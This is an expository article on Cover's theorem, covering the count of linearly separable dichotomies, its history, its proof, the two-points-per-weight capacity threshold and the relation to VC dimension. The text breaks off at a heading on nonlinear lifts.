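# Cover's theorem on linear separability in high dimensions, and its limits

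## Linear classifiers and the question Cover answered

Cover's theorem, a result in combinatorial geometry, gives the exact number of ways a flat boundary can divide N points in d-dimensional space into two classes, provided the points avoid certain special arrangements. Thomas Cover, an American information theorist at Stanford University, published it in 1965. When no flat boundary separates two classes in the original measurements, a common technique is to compute further measurements from them with a nonlinear rule and look for a flat boundary in the larger space. Machine-learning courses usually present the theorem as a justification for this technique, which it does support, though less directly than people often assume.

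### Weighted sums and hyperplanes

A linear classifier takes an input of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products to get w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. It puts the input in the positive class if this sum is greater than a threshold t, and in the negative class if it is smaller. A bank that adds points for income, subtracts points for debt and lends to everyone above a cutoff is using a linear classifier with n = 2. Training a linear classifier means choosing the weights and the threshold using labeled examples.

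The inputs whose total equals t form a hyperplane, which is a flat set with one dimension fewer than the space around it. A hyperplane is a point on a line, a line in a plane, and a plane in three-dimensional space. The weight vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane, and t determines how far the hyperplane is from the origin.

A dichotomy assigns each of N points to one of two classes, so there are 2^N dichotomies. This total counts a dichotomy and its mirror image, with the class names swapped, as two. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) uses the same convention. Some authors count each pair once, which halves every total. A dichotomy is linearly separable when some hyperplane has all points of one class on one side and all points of the other class on the other. It is homogeneously separable when a hyperplane through the origin separates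 the classes, which is the case t = 0.

Homogeneous separation looks like a severe restriction. On a line, the only hyperplane through the origin is the origin itself, so the points 1, 2 and 3 always land on the same side. But a small trick removes the restriction. Append a constant 1 to every point, and let −t be the weight on that new coordinate. Then

w·x − t = (w, −t)·(x, 1),

and a hyperplane anywhere in n dimensions has become a hyperplane through the origin in n + 1. The points 1, 2 and 3 turn into (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1) in the plane, and the weights (1, −2.5) now separate the third from the other two, just as a cut at 2.5 does on the original line. This is why the theory can deal with hyperplanes through the origin only and lose nothing. The number that matters is d, the count of adjustable weights, and for a plain linear classifier with a threshold d = n + 1.

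### A labeling that no line can produce

Take the four corners of a square, (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and put a corner in the positive class when exactly one of its coordinates is 1. This is the logical function "exclusive or", or XOR. The positive corners are diagonally opposite each other, and so are the negative ones. A line that separated them would need weights and a threshold satisfying four inequalities:

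- w₁ > t, for the corner (1,0)
- w₂ > t, for the corner (0,1)
- 0 < t, for the corner (0,0)
- w₁ + w₂ < t, for the corner (1,1)

Adding the first two gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t, and adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ < 2t. Both cannot hold, so no such line exists. Swapping the class names reverses every inequality and leads to the same contradiction. Geometrically, the two diagonals cross at their midpoint. This point lies between two positive corners, so it would have to be on the positive side of the line, but it also lies between two negative corners, so it would have to be on the negative side too. In general, two finite sets of points are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls (the smallest convex shapes containing each set) do not meet.

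A line can produce 14 of the 16 dichotomies of the square's corners: the two that put all corners in one class, the eight that isolate a single corner, and the four that split the corners into two adjacent pairs. It cannot produce XOR or its mirror image. Adding a coordinate makes these two separable. Tao, in *Linear Classification*, sends each corner (x, y) to (x, y, xy), and a plane then separates the XOR classes in three dimensions.

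A line can produce 14 of the 16 dichotomies of a square's four corners, but the fraction falls in higher dimensions. Planes can produce 104 of the 256 dichotomies of a cube's eight corners. For the sixteen corners of a four-dimensional cube, hyperplanes can produce 1,882 of 65,536, or under 3%. Cover asked, in general, how many of the 2^N dichotomies of N points a hyperplane with d weights can realize.

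### Where the count came from

Geometers had most of the answer a century earlier, from work on an equivalent problem about dividing space into regions. For a fixed point x, weight vectors w with w·x > 0 put x in the positive class, and those with w·x < 0 put it in the negative class. The boundary between them, w·x = 0, is a hyperplane through the origin in weight space. N points give N such hyperplanes, which cut weight space into regions. All weight vectors inside one region label the N points identically, and crossing a boundary changes the label of one point. The number of homogeneously separable dichotomies therefore equals the number of regions.

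Cover and Efron report in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* that Jakob Steiner counted the regions in two and three dimensions in 1826, and that the theorem is sometimes named after him for that reason. In the plane, N distinct lines through the origin make 2N wedges. In space, N planes through the origin make N² − N + 2 regions, as long as no three of them share a line. Four such planes make 14 regions, as in the example of the square above. Its corners with a 1 appended are four points in three dimensions, and the four corresponding planes cut the weight space into one region for each separable labeling.

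The Swiss mathematician Ludwig Schläfli extended the count to any number of dimensions in *Theorie der vielfachen Kontinuität*, a treatise he wrote between 1850 and 1852. According to *From bocce to positivity* (2014), he and others tried repeatedly to publish it, but it did not appear in print until 1901, six years after his death.

J. G. Wendel put the result to a different use in 1962, finding the probability that N random points on a sphere all lie in some common hemisphere. If the distribution of the points is symmetric about the origin, replacing any point by its antipode gives an equally likely configuration. Once the points are fixed up to sign, all 2^N choices of signs are thus equally likely. A choice of signs puts all the points in one hemisphere exactly when the corresponding dichotomy is homogeneously separable, because flipping the sign of every negative-class point turns "w·x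 < 0" into "w·x > 0". The probability is therefore Schläfli's number divided by 2^N. Three random points on a circle lie in a common semicircle with probability 6/8, and four random points on an ordinary sphere lie in a common hemisphere with probability 14/16, which is also the share of separable labelings of the square's corners.

Engineers reached the same number through threshold logic, the study of circuits built from gates that add up weighted binary inputs and switch on when the total passes a threshold. A natural question is how many logical functions such a gate can compute. Each function of n binary inputs is a dichotomy of the corners of an n-dimensional cube, though for cubes of three or more dimensions the formula gives only an upper bound, since too many corners share a plane. Robert Winder, in a 1962 Princeton dissertation, was among those who applied the region count to separable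 partitions. Cover also names Cameron, Joseph, and the trio of Perkins, Whitmore and Willis, and remarks that all of them used some variant of Schläfli's proof. *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes* (2024) likewise credits Schläfli with the count and Wendel with its probabilistic form, and describes several independent proofs of an equivalent result in the early 1960s, so priority is not a good reason to name the count after Cover.

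Cover connected the count to machines that learn. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford was building adaptive threshold units, and experiments by Koford and Brown, who were working on them, suggested that such a unit could learn to classify about two random patterns for each adjustable weight. Koford conjectured that this was the true average. In February 1964 Cover, then at the Stanford Research Institute, wrote his report on linear threshold units for the US Air Force's Rome Air Development Center. In it he gave a new proof of the count and confirmed Koford's conjecture. If labels are assigned by coin flips and patterns arrive one at a time, the expected number of patterns that a unit with d adjustable weights can handle before separation fails is 2d.

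Two other parts of the report went beyond the threshold-logic work it drew on. Cover observed that the argument requires only a list of d measurements on each object, φ(x) = (φ₁(x), …, φ_d(x)), and a classifier that is linear in those measurements, which need not be the original coordinates. Spheres, quadric surfaces and polynomial surfaces of any fixed degree become hyperplanes once the measurements include the right products of coordinates, so the same formula counts the dichotomies they can produce. Cover also asked when the training examples determine the class of a new point, and found that with random labels this takes a surprisingly large number of examples. Cover's doctoral thesis followed in the same year, and the paper that most people cite, "Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities with Applications in Pattern Recognition", appeared in 1965.

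### Two statements under one name

"Cover's theorem" now has two meanings. One is the exact count, together with the probability obtained by dividing it by 2^N. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) uses the name in this sense. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) calls the same result by the more descriptive name "function-counting theorem".

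The other is the slogan that a "complex" classification problem, mapped nonlinearly into a high-dimensional space, is "more likely" to be linearly separable there than in a low-dimensional space. A longer version adds that the space must not be densely populated. People often credit the slogan to Cover and cite the 1965 paper.

The slogan's wording is probably not Cover's. The 1964 report already has the nonlinear measurements, the count and the capacity of two patterns per weight, but it has no such sentence. Its closest remark, that "many interesting nonlinear surfaces in the pattern space can be mapped into hyperplanes", concerns what the formula covers, not likelihood. The more likely source is a widely used textbook, Haykin (2011), *Neural Networks and Learning Machines*, which has a section titled "Cover's Theorem on the Separability of Patterns". Choe (2012), *Haykin Chapter 5*, a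 set of lecture slides on that chapter, presents the slogan as the theorem and then gives the exact probability. The sentence was in circulation by 2002, so if Haykin wrote it, it dates from an earlier edition. The attribution to Haykin is inferred from where the sentence appears, and someone else may have written it first.

The authorship matters because the two statements are not equivalent. "More likely" requires a probability, which the theorem defines by fixing the points and treating all 2^N dichotomies as equally likely. The formula gives the share of dichotomies that a hyperplane can realize, and this share rises with d. But someone with a classification problem has one particular dichotomy, which was not drawn at random, and a given set of measurements either separates it or does not. Nothing in the theorem corresponds to the word "complex". The proviso about dense population reflects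 the dependence on N relative to d, but does not show how sharp that dependence is.

In Cover's report, 2d is the mean and median number of patterns that can be separated in d dimensions when labels are random, and point sets of any size have some separable dichotomies. Choe's list of consequences is similarly loose in giving 2d as the maximum.

### What the count assumes

The exact theorem is not in dispute, but how useful it is for understanding a real classifier depends on five conditions. Cover had already marked several of these as open or set them aside in 1964.

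- The points are in general position, meaning that every set of d or fewer of the lifted points is linearly independent. When they are not, fewer dichotomies are separable, and *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* notes that the exact number becomes harder to determine. Cover listed a relaxation of this condition among the topics for future reports.
- The things to be separated are single points. A photograph is one point, but the photographs that one object can produce, from every angle and in every light, form a continuous set, and a useful classifier has to keep the whole set on one side.
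- Any separation counts, however narrow. A hyperplane that clears the nearest point by a hair is worth as much in the formula as one with room to spare. Cover left out of account the tendency of training procedures to place the hyperplane midway between the classes.
- The measurements φ are fixed before anyone looks at the labels. A neural network adjusts its measurements to the labels during training, and the capacity of networks was another topic that Cover left for later.
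- All labelings are equally likely. The count itself does not need this, but every statement about the probability of separation does. Real categories tend to form clusters, and the 1964 analysis explicitly excludes what Cover called "bunching according to category".

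## The counting theorem and its proof

### General position

A set of vectors is linearly independent when none of them is a weighted sum of the others. N points in d dimensions are in general position when every set of d or fewer of them is linearly independent. If there are fewer than d points, this means that all N are linearly independent. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) covers both cases by requiring every subset of size up to the smaller of d and N to be linearly independent.

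In one dimension, general position rules out only the point 0. In two dimensions, it also rules out two points on the same line through the origin. Appending a constant 1 to points in the plane makes d equal to 3. Three vectors (x, y, 1) are linearly dependent exactly when the three original points lie on one line, so general position then means that no three points are collinear. The corners of a square with one corner at (0,0) satisfy this condition. They would not be in general position without the appended 1, because (0,0) would be the zero vector, where w·x is zero for any weights w.

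Cover defined general position for lifted points in two equivalent ways. In the first, the N vectors φ(x) are the rows of a matrix with d columns, and every set of d rows must have a nonzero determinant. Full rank requires this of only one set of d rows. In the second, no d of the points may lie on a single surface w·φ(x) = 0. (The 1964 report prints "d + 1" here, which would allow some sets that are not in general position.) If the points are drawn independently from a distribution that gives every such surface probability zero, they are in general position with probability one.

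### The theorem

For N points in general position in d dimensions, the number of homogeneously separable dichotomies is

C(N,d) = 2 · [ binom(N−1, 0) + binom(N−1, 1) + … + binom(N−1, d−1) ],

where binom(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of m, and is zero when k is greater than m. Four points with three weights give 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14.

When N is at most d, the bracket contains every nonzero binomial coefficient for N−1. These add up to 2^(N−1), so C(N,d) = 2^N and every dichotomy is separable. This also follows directly if the points are linearly independent, because the equations w·x₁ = ±1, …, w·x_N = ±1 then have a solution for any choice of signs.

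The formula counts labelings of a fixed set of points, and involves neither randomness nor learning. A dichotomy is counted if a separating w exists, whether or not any training procedure would find it. Cover introduced the result in 1964 right after quoting Wendel's theorem on random points, to show that the underlying problem was "combinatorial rather than probabilistic". The abstract of the published paper, *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (Cover, 1965), describes the work as a direct application of "a theorem in classical combinatorial geometry".

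*Statistical learning theory of structured data* (Pastore, Rotondo and colleagues, 2020) identifies two ideas behind the theorem. The first is that the number of separable labelings depends only on N and d, which is not obvious, since one might expect it to depend on where the points are. The second is that this number obeys a recurrence that can be solved. The proof below, which follows Cover's, establishes both at once.

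### Adding one point

The proof is by induction on the number of points. Suppose that any N points in general position have C(N,d) separable dichotomies, for every d. Now add a point y so that all N + 1 points are in general position. Deleting y from a separable dichotomy of the larger set leaves a separable dichotomy of the original N points. It is therefore enough to count the labels y can take in each of the C(N,d) separable dichotomies of the original points.

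It can always take at least one, and it can take both exactly when some hyperplane that separates the original points passes through y.

Suppose first that such a hyperplane exists, with weight vector w, so that w·y = 0. The original points satisfy finitely many strict inequalities, and a small enough change in w leaves all of them true. For small ε > 0, changing w to w + εy puts y on the positive side, because (w + εy)·y = ε|y|². Changing w to w − εy puts y on the negative side, so both labels are possible.

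For the converse, suppose that u and v both separate the original points in the required way, but u puts y in the positive class and v puts it in the negative class. Let a = u·y and b = −v·y, which are both positive numbers, and let w = bu + av. On each original point u and v have the same sign, so w has that sign too. On y the two contributions cancel:

w·y = b(u·y) + a(v·y) = ba − ab = 0.

The hyperplane of w therefore separates the original points and passes through y.

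Let M be the number of original dichotomies that a hyperplane through y can realize. Each of these extends to two dichotomies of the larger set, and each of the others extends to one. The new total is 2M + (C(N,d) − M), or C(N,d) + M.

The corners of a square illustrate this. A line can realize all eight labelings of (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). A line through the fourth corner, (1,1), cannot have (0,0) on one side and both (1,0) and (0,1) on the other. If (1,0) and (0,1) are on the same side, so is their midpoint, and so is (0,0), because the midpoint lies between (1,1) and (0,0). This excludes one labeling and its mirror image. With each of the remaining six labelings, the new corner can take either label, while each of the two excluded ones forces its label. The four corners therefore have 2 · 6 + 2 = 14 labelings that a line can realize.

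### Losing a dimension

It remains to find M. The weight vectors with w·y = 0 form a space of d − 1 dimensions, perpendicular to y. For these vectors, the part of a point x that runs along y contributes nothing to w·x. It can be subtracted, which leaves the projection

x′ = x − (x·y / y·y) y,

and w·x = w·x′. So w separates the original points exactly when it separates their projections, and M is the number of separable dichotomies of N projected points in d − 1 dimensions.

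The induction hypothesis gives this number as C(N,d−1), provided the projected points are in general position. Short versions of the proof tend not to check this condition. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, writes only that fixing a point on the hyperplane removes one degree of freedom, and Cover assumes the condition in his own report. To check it, suppose some d − 1 or fewer of the projections were dependent, so that c₁x₁′ + c₂x₂′ + … = 0 with coefficients not all zero. Then c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … would be a multiple of y, so those points and y would form a dependent set of at most d points, which general position rules out. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* states the same fact in terms of dimension: the projections of any group of points span exactly one dimension fewer than the group and y together.

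Hence

C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1).

Cover repeated the projection to count separations under constraints. If the hyperplane must pass through k given independent points, and the projections of the other N points stay in general position, then C(N,d−k) dichotomies of those N points remain. For example, lines in the plane can normally separate N points in N² − N + 2 ways, but in only 2N ways if they must pass through one given point.

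### Solving the recurrence

Two boundary values complete the proof. A single nonzero point can go in either class, so C(1,d) = 2 for every d ≥ 1. With no weights, the sum w·x is always zero and separates nothing, so C(N,0) = 0. The same holds for any negative d that appears in the algebra.

Orhan applies the recurrence to its own right-hand side again and again:

- C(N,d) = C(N−1, d) + C(N−1, d−1)
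- C(N,d) = C(N−2, d) + 2C(N−2, d−1) + C(N−2, d−2)
- C(N,d) = C(N−3, d) + 3C(N−3, d−1) + 3C(N−3, d−2) + C(N−3, d−3)

Applying the recurrence repeatedly produces coefficients that are the rows of Pascal's triangle. After N − 1 applications, every term is a count for a single point, and C(N,d) is the sum over k of binom(N−1, k) · C(1, d−k). The last factor is 2 for k up to d − 1 and zero beyond that, so C(N,d) = 2 Σ binom(N−1, k), with k running from 0 to d − 1.

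Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2019), in *Counting the learnable functions of structured data*, explain the binomial coefficients by counting paths. Going from N points down to one takes N − 1 steps, and each step either keeps the dimension or lowers it by one. There are binom(N−1, k) paths with exactly k steps that lower it.

### Small cases

Below the top row, each entry in this table is the sum of the entry directly above it and the one to the left of that. The d = 1 column has nothing to its left, so its value stays at 2.

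| N | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 | All dichotomies, 2^N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 22 | 30 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 32 | 52 | 62 | 64 |
| 7 | 2 | 14 | 44 | 84 | 114 | 128 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 58 | 128 | 198 | 256 |

The d = 2 column, which covers distinct points on a line with a free threshold, is easy to check by hand. The threshold can fall in any of the N − 1 gaps between neighboring points, with the positive class on either side, which gives 2(N − 1) labelings. Two more labelings put every point in the same class, so the total is 2N.

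With d fixed, the number of linearly separable dichotomies grows only about as fast as N^(d−1), while the total number of dichotomies doubles with each new point. For eight points and four weights, the formula gives 128 separable dichotomies, but the corners of a cube have only 104 because they are not in general position. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that the formula is an upper bound for any set of points.

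### Which labelings fail

When there is one more point than weights, 2^N − 2 of the 2^N dichotomies are linearly separable. The table has 6 of 8, 14 of 16, 30 of 32 and 62 of 64. The two that are not separable are always a dichotomy and its mirror image, and a short calculation identifies them.

Take four points in the plane, no three on a line, with a 1 appended to each. Four vectors in three dimensions satisfy a linear relation

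a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ = 0.

In general position none of the coefficients is zero, and the relation is unique up to an overall factor. Taking the inner product with any weight vector w gives

a₁(w·x₁) + a₂(w·x₂) + a₃(w·x₃) + a₄(w·x₄) = 0.

If every w·xᵢ had the same sign as its coefficient aᵢ, all four terms aᵢ(w·xᵢ) would be positive and could not add up to zero. So no line can produce the labeling given by the signs of the coefficients, and by symmetry none can produce the opposite labeling. Since the theorem gives 14 separable dichotomies out of 16, these two are the only inseparable ones.

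For the corners of a square the relation is

(0,0,1) + (1,1,1) − (1,0,1) − (0,1,1) = 0.

The signs pair up opposite corners, so the labelings that fail are XOR and its mirror image.

Now take the triangle with corners (0,0), (3,0) and (0,3), and put the fourth point at (1,1), inside it. The relation becomes

(0,0,1) + (3,0,1) + (0,3,1) − 3(1,1,1) = 0.

The three corners have the same sign and the inner point has the opposite one. A line can now split the four points into two pairs in every possible way, but it cannot separate the inner point from the three corners, because any half-plane that contains all three corners contains the whole triangle.

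Moving the fourth point from outside the triangle to inside thus changes which labelings a line can realize, but not how many.

The same argument works in any dimension. Johann Radon proved in 1921 that any n + 2 points in n dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls meet. The points with positive coefficients form one group, and those with negative coefficients form the other. A linear classifier with a threshold has d = n + 1 weights, so it cannot realize every dichotomy of d + 1 points, however they are arranged.

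### The same count in weight space

The recurrence counts regions in weight space, where each data point corresponds to a hyperplane and each separable dichotomy to a region. The N existing hyperplanes cut a new one into C(N,d−1) pieces. Each piece divides one existing region in two, so the number of regions grows by C(N,d−1). Cover sketched this older argument before giving the proof in terms of points.

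Weight space also explains why the formula has a factor of 2 and uses N − 1 rather than N. Replacing w by −w reverses every label, so the regions come in opposite pairs. The hyperplane of any one data point x₁ separates the two regions in each pair, so we can count the regions on the positive side and double the result. *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* (2026) does this by taking a flat slice parallel to that hyperplane, such as w·x₁ = 1. Every region on the positive side meets the slice, since any weight vector there can be rescaled to lie on it. The slice has d − 1 dimensions, and the other N − 1 hyperplanes cut it into pieces without all passing through a common point. The sum in brackets in Cover's formula is the number of pieces. For four points in the plane, the slice is a plane crossed by three lines, which make seven pieces, so there are 14 regions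 in total.

Another version of the theorem, also in Cover's report, concerns the classifier's outputs. For each w, the N sums (w·x₁, …, w·x_N) are the coordinates of a point in N-dimensional space. When N is at least d, these points fill a d-dimensional subspace as w varies. The signs of the coordinates divide N-dimensional space into 2^N orthants, one for each dichotomy, and a dichotomy is separable when the subspace enters its orthant. So a d-dimensional subspace in general position passes through C(N,d) orthants. For example, a plane through the origin in three-dimensional space that contains none of the coordinate axes passes through six of the eight orthants.

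Cover and Efron proved in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* that the total number of faces of each dimension, added up over all regions, depends only on N and d. Like the number of regions, it stays the same when the points move. A region has one wall for each point whose label can be flipped, with the other labels unchanged, so that the dichotomy remains separable. The other hyperplanes cut each of the N hyperplanes into C(N−1,d−1) pieces, and each piece is a wall of two regions, so the total over all regions is 2N · C(N−1,d−1) walls. With four points and three weights, this is 48 walls for 14 regions. A separable labeling of four points in the plane therefore has on average about 3.4 points that can each switch class while the labeling stays separable, for both the square and the triangle.

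*An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (He and Little, 2023) points out that Cover's formula counts the regions but gives no way to list them. A list would help in finding the hyperplane with the fewest mistakes when none separates the classes. He and Little work in a slice of weight space that is not parallel to any of the hyperplanes. Four lines then divide the plane into 11 cells, three of them bounded. The labelings of the eight unbounded cells come in opposite pairs. Those of the bounded cells have no opposites in the slice, so adding the three missing opposites again gives 14. He and Little also prove that the search need not visit every cell, because for points in general position in n dimensions it is enough to try the hyperplanes that pass through n of the data points, in both orientations. Their algorithm takes at most 1.2 seconds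 for 150 points in three dimensions, but its running time grows roughly as N^(n+1), so it is practical only when there are few input dimensions.

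## The threshold at two points per weight

In the table of small cases, half of all dichotomies are separable when N = 2d: 2 of 4, 8 of 16, 32 of 64 and 128 of 256. This holds for every d. When d is large, nearly all dichotomies are separable if N is a little below 2d, and almost none are if N is a little above it.

### Separability as a coin-toss problem

Suppose someone labels N points in general position by tossing a fair coin for each. All 2^N dichotomies are then equally likely, and the probability of getting a separable one is

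P(N,d) = C(N,d) / 2^N = [ binom(N−1, 0) + … + binom(N−1, d−1) ] / 2^(N−1).

Each term binom(N−1, k) / 2^(N−1) is the probability of exactly k heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. So P(N,d) is the probability of at most d − 1 heads in N − 1 tosses.

These N − 1 tosses correspond to the N − 1 steps of the path-counting argument in the previous section, and are separate from the tosses that chose the labels. If a coin toss decides each step, with heads removing one dimension and tails removing none, P(N,d) is the probability that at least one dimension is left after the last step.

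When d = 10, 10 points correspond to nine tosses, which cannot produce more than nine heads, so separation is certain. With 15 points, the probability of separation is 91%. With 20 points there are 19 tosses, and nine heads or fewer means more tails than heads. This has probability exactly one half, because an odd number of tosses cannot end in a tie. The probability falls to 15% for 25 points. With 30 points it is 3.1%, since 16,489,546 of the 536,870,912 possible sequences of 29 tosses have nine heads or fewer. With 40 points it is about 0.05%.

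The argument for 20 points works for any d, because 2d points give 2d − 1 tosses, which is an odd number, and a limit of d − 1 heads. Cover also stated this algebraically, as the result that 2d random linear inequalities in d unknowns have a solution with probability one half.

### Why the drop sharpens

The number of heads in N − 1 tosses has mean (N − 1)/2 and standard deviation √(N − 1)/2. For large N its distribution is close to a normal curve. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Then, ignoring differences that vanish as N grows,

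P(N,d) ≈ Φ( (2d − N) / √N ).

Orhan derives the same approximation in a different notation and finds that it follows the exact curve closely. For 30 points and 10 weights, the approximation gives 3.4%, while the exact value is 3.1%.

When the number of points per weight, α = N/d, is held fixed, the quantity inside Φ becomes √d · (2 − α)/√α. If α is below 2, this is positive and grows in proportion to √d, so the probability tends to 1. If α is above 2, it is negative and its magnitude grows at the same rate, so the probability tends to 0. At α = 2 it is zero for every d, so the probability is one half.

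| Points per weight, N/d | d = 10 | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 91% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1.8 | 69% | 93% | over 99.99% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2.2 | 33% | 9% | under 0.01% |
| 2.5 | 15% | 0.08% | under 0.01% |

The limits do not depend on the normal approximation, because they also follow from the law of large numbers. The share of heads in a long run of tosses settles near one half. The probability that a random labeling is separable equals the probability of fewer than d heads, which for large N means a share below about d/N. As N grows, this probability approaches one if d/N is fixed above one half and zero if d/N is fixed below one half.

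In absolute terms the drop gets wider as d grows, since it takes place over a range of N proportional to √d. It looks sharper on a plot against N/d because √d grows more slowly than d. Cover's report states the result in terms of the dimension, with the probability that N points are separable in N/2 + (a/2)√N dimensions tending to Φ(a). For 10,000 points with random labels, the chance of separability is about 2% in 4,900 dimensions, 50% in 5,000, 84% in 5,050 and about 98% in 5,100.

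### Points that keep arriving

Suppose points arrive one at a time, each labeled by a coin flip, until no hyperplane separates the two labels. Let L be the number of points that arrived before the one that made separation impossible. Adding points to an inseparable set cannot make it separable, so L is at least m exactly when the first m points are separable, which has probability P(m,d).

Mehlig (2019), in *Artifical Neural Networks*, obtains the distribution of L by subtracting consecutive probabilities:

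Pr(L = m) = P(m,d) − P(m+1,d) = binom(m−1, d−1) / 2^m.

This is also the probability that the d-th head in a series of fair coin tosses comes on toss m, which requires exactly d − 1 heads in the first m − 1 tosses and then a head on toss m. Each head takes two tosses on average, so d heads take 2d. A linear classifier with d weights can therefore store 2d random patterns on average.

This is easy to check with a single weight. The points are nonzero numbers, and the only choice is whether the positive numbers or the negative ones go in the positive class. The first label settles that choice, and each later label has a probability of one half of agreeing with it. The run of separable points therefore ends after one point half the time, after two points a quarter of the time, and so on, for an average of two.

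The median is 2d as well, because L reaches 2d with probability exactly one half. The standard deviation is √(2d), so a classifier with 10 weights stores 20 random patterns on average, give or take four or five, and one with 1,000 weights stores 2,000, give or take 45. Based on these results, Cover proposed 2d as the natural definition of separating capacity. This capacity is lower if the classifier must leave a margin.

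### What happens at 2d itself

A linear classifier fails on half of all labelings of 2d points, however large d is. The probability of separation also stays close to one half when the number of points is close to 2d. For d = 1,000, it is 50.9% with 1,999 points, 50% with 2,000 and 49.1% with 2,001. If the first 2,000 points are separable, the probability that all 2,001 are separable is 98%. The theorem is therefore misstated when it is summarized, as it commonly is, as saying that a large linear classifier can almost certainly memorize up to 2d random labels and will almost certainly fail with any more.

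The limits require N/d to stay a fixed distance from 2 as d grows. Häberle and Bölcskei include this condition correctly in their formula, which sets N to 2d(1 − ε) for a fixed ε, but they omit it when they explain that the probability tends to one as long as N is below 2d. With N = 2d − 1, the probability tends to one half. Almost all labelings are separable when N is below 2d by many times √(2d).

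For large d, 2d is a maximum only for typical labelings, though Mehlig, like Choe, treats it as a maximum without that qualification. With 1,000 weights and 2,200 points, about one labeling in 100,000 is separable, but that is still more than 10^650 labelings.

### The points that fix the boundary

The number 2d also appears in a question about separable labelings only. Each wall of a labeling's region in weight space belongs to a data point, as explained in the previous section. Deleting the points that contribute no wall leaves the region unchanged, so the remaining points determine the whole set of separating hyperplanes. These remaining points are called extreme points because, when every negative-class point x is replaced by −x, they lie along the edges of the cone that the resulting vectors span.

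On a line with a free threshold, d is 2 and there are always two extreme points, which limit how far the threshold can move. They are the points on either side of the threshold if it falls between two neighboring points, or the two outermost points if all points are in one class.

In higher dimensions the number varies with the labeling, but dividing the total number of walls by the number of regions gives the average over all separable labelings:

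2N · C(N−1,d−1) / C(N,d).

With d = 10, this average is 16.3 for 20 points, so most of the points matter. For 1,000 points it is still just under 18. Cover and Efron show in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* that the average rises steadily toward 2(d − 1). The abstract of Cover's 1965 paper gives the rounder figure of 2d.

Cover and Efron found the limit surprising. For random points on an ordinary sphere that happen to lie in one hemisphere, the expected number of corners of their convex hull approaches four as the number of points grows, whereas for random points in a plane it grows without bound. Cover and Efron describe the typical region of weight space as having, loosely speaking, a cube for its cross-section, and a cube of d − 1 dimensions has 2(d − 1) faces.

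The number of extreme points in a single labeling can be far from the average. If 1,000 points on a circle in the plane all belong to the same class, every one of them is extreme, because a line can come close to any of them from outside the circle. The average over all separable labelings of these points is just under four.

In either sense, 2d does not measure how well the classifier will do on points it has not seen.

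### Capacity and VC dimension

Another standard measure of a classifier's flexibility is its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that can be arranged so that a class of classifiers can realize every dichotomy of them. For hyperplanes through the origin in d dimensions, the VC dimension is d, because they can realize every dichotomy of d linearly independent points but, as the previous section showed, cannot do so for any set of d + 1 points.

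Separation capacity is 2d for the same classifiers because it requires only half of the labelings to be separable, though for almost every arrangement of the points. The VC dimension requires every labeling to be separable, but for just one favorable arrangement. Cover did not define separation capacity formally. Häberle and Bölcskei define it, for a feature map φ, as the largest N such that, for almost every choice of N inputs, at least half of all dichotomies are separable after the lift. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of all choices.

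Almost all labelings of a set of points can be separable even when many are not. With 1,000 weights and 1,500 points in general position, fewer than one labeling in 10^38 is inseparable, so for any practical purpose a random labeling will be separable. But there are so many labelings that more than 10^400 of them are inseparable, and a single one is enough to keep the VC dimension below 1,500.

The capacity is not always twice the VC dimension, as an example from Häberle and Bölcskei shows. Choose a region A of the input space such that both A and the rest of the space have positive volume. Let φ leave every input outside A unchanged and send every input inside A to the zero vector. The VC dimension is still d, because hyperplanes through the origin can realize every labeling of d linearly independent points outside A. The separation capacity is zero, because no hyperplane through the origin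 can put the zero vector on either side. Since A has positive volume, the inputs sent there are not a negligible exception, and the definition of capacity fails even for N = 1. Capacity is above the VC dimension for plain linear classifiers and below it for this map, so neither number bounds the other.

The example is a special case of a formula they prove for any φ regular enough to have well-defined volumes. For each region of the input space with positive volume, the lifted inputs span a space of some dimension. The capacity is twice the smallest of these dimensions. If φ computes ten measurements, but seven of them are zero throughout some region, the capacity is at most 6 instead of 20.

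The definition is therefore very strict, because the size of the region does not matter. If only one input in a million falls in the region where seven measurements vanish, a realistic sample will contain few such inputs or none, and a hyperplane will separate about as many random labelings as if the region did not exist. The capacity is still at most 6, because there is a tiny but nonzero probability that all N inputs fall in that region. For a map of this kind, the capacity is a guarantee for almost every sample and can be much lower than a typical sample allows.

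Polynomial measurements do not have this problem. Any weighted sum of polynomials is also a polynomial, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a region of positive volume is zero everywhere. The lifted inputs from a small region therefore span as many dimensions as those from the whole space, and the capacity is twice the number of linearly independent measurements.

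## How a nonlinear lift makes labelings separable

Cover's count applies to curved surfaces as well as hyperplanes, because its N vectors can be any measurements computed from the objects.

### From hyperplanes to curved surfaces

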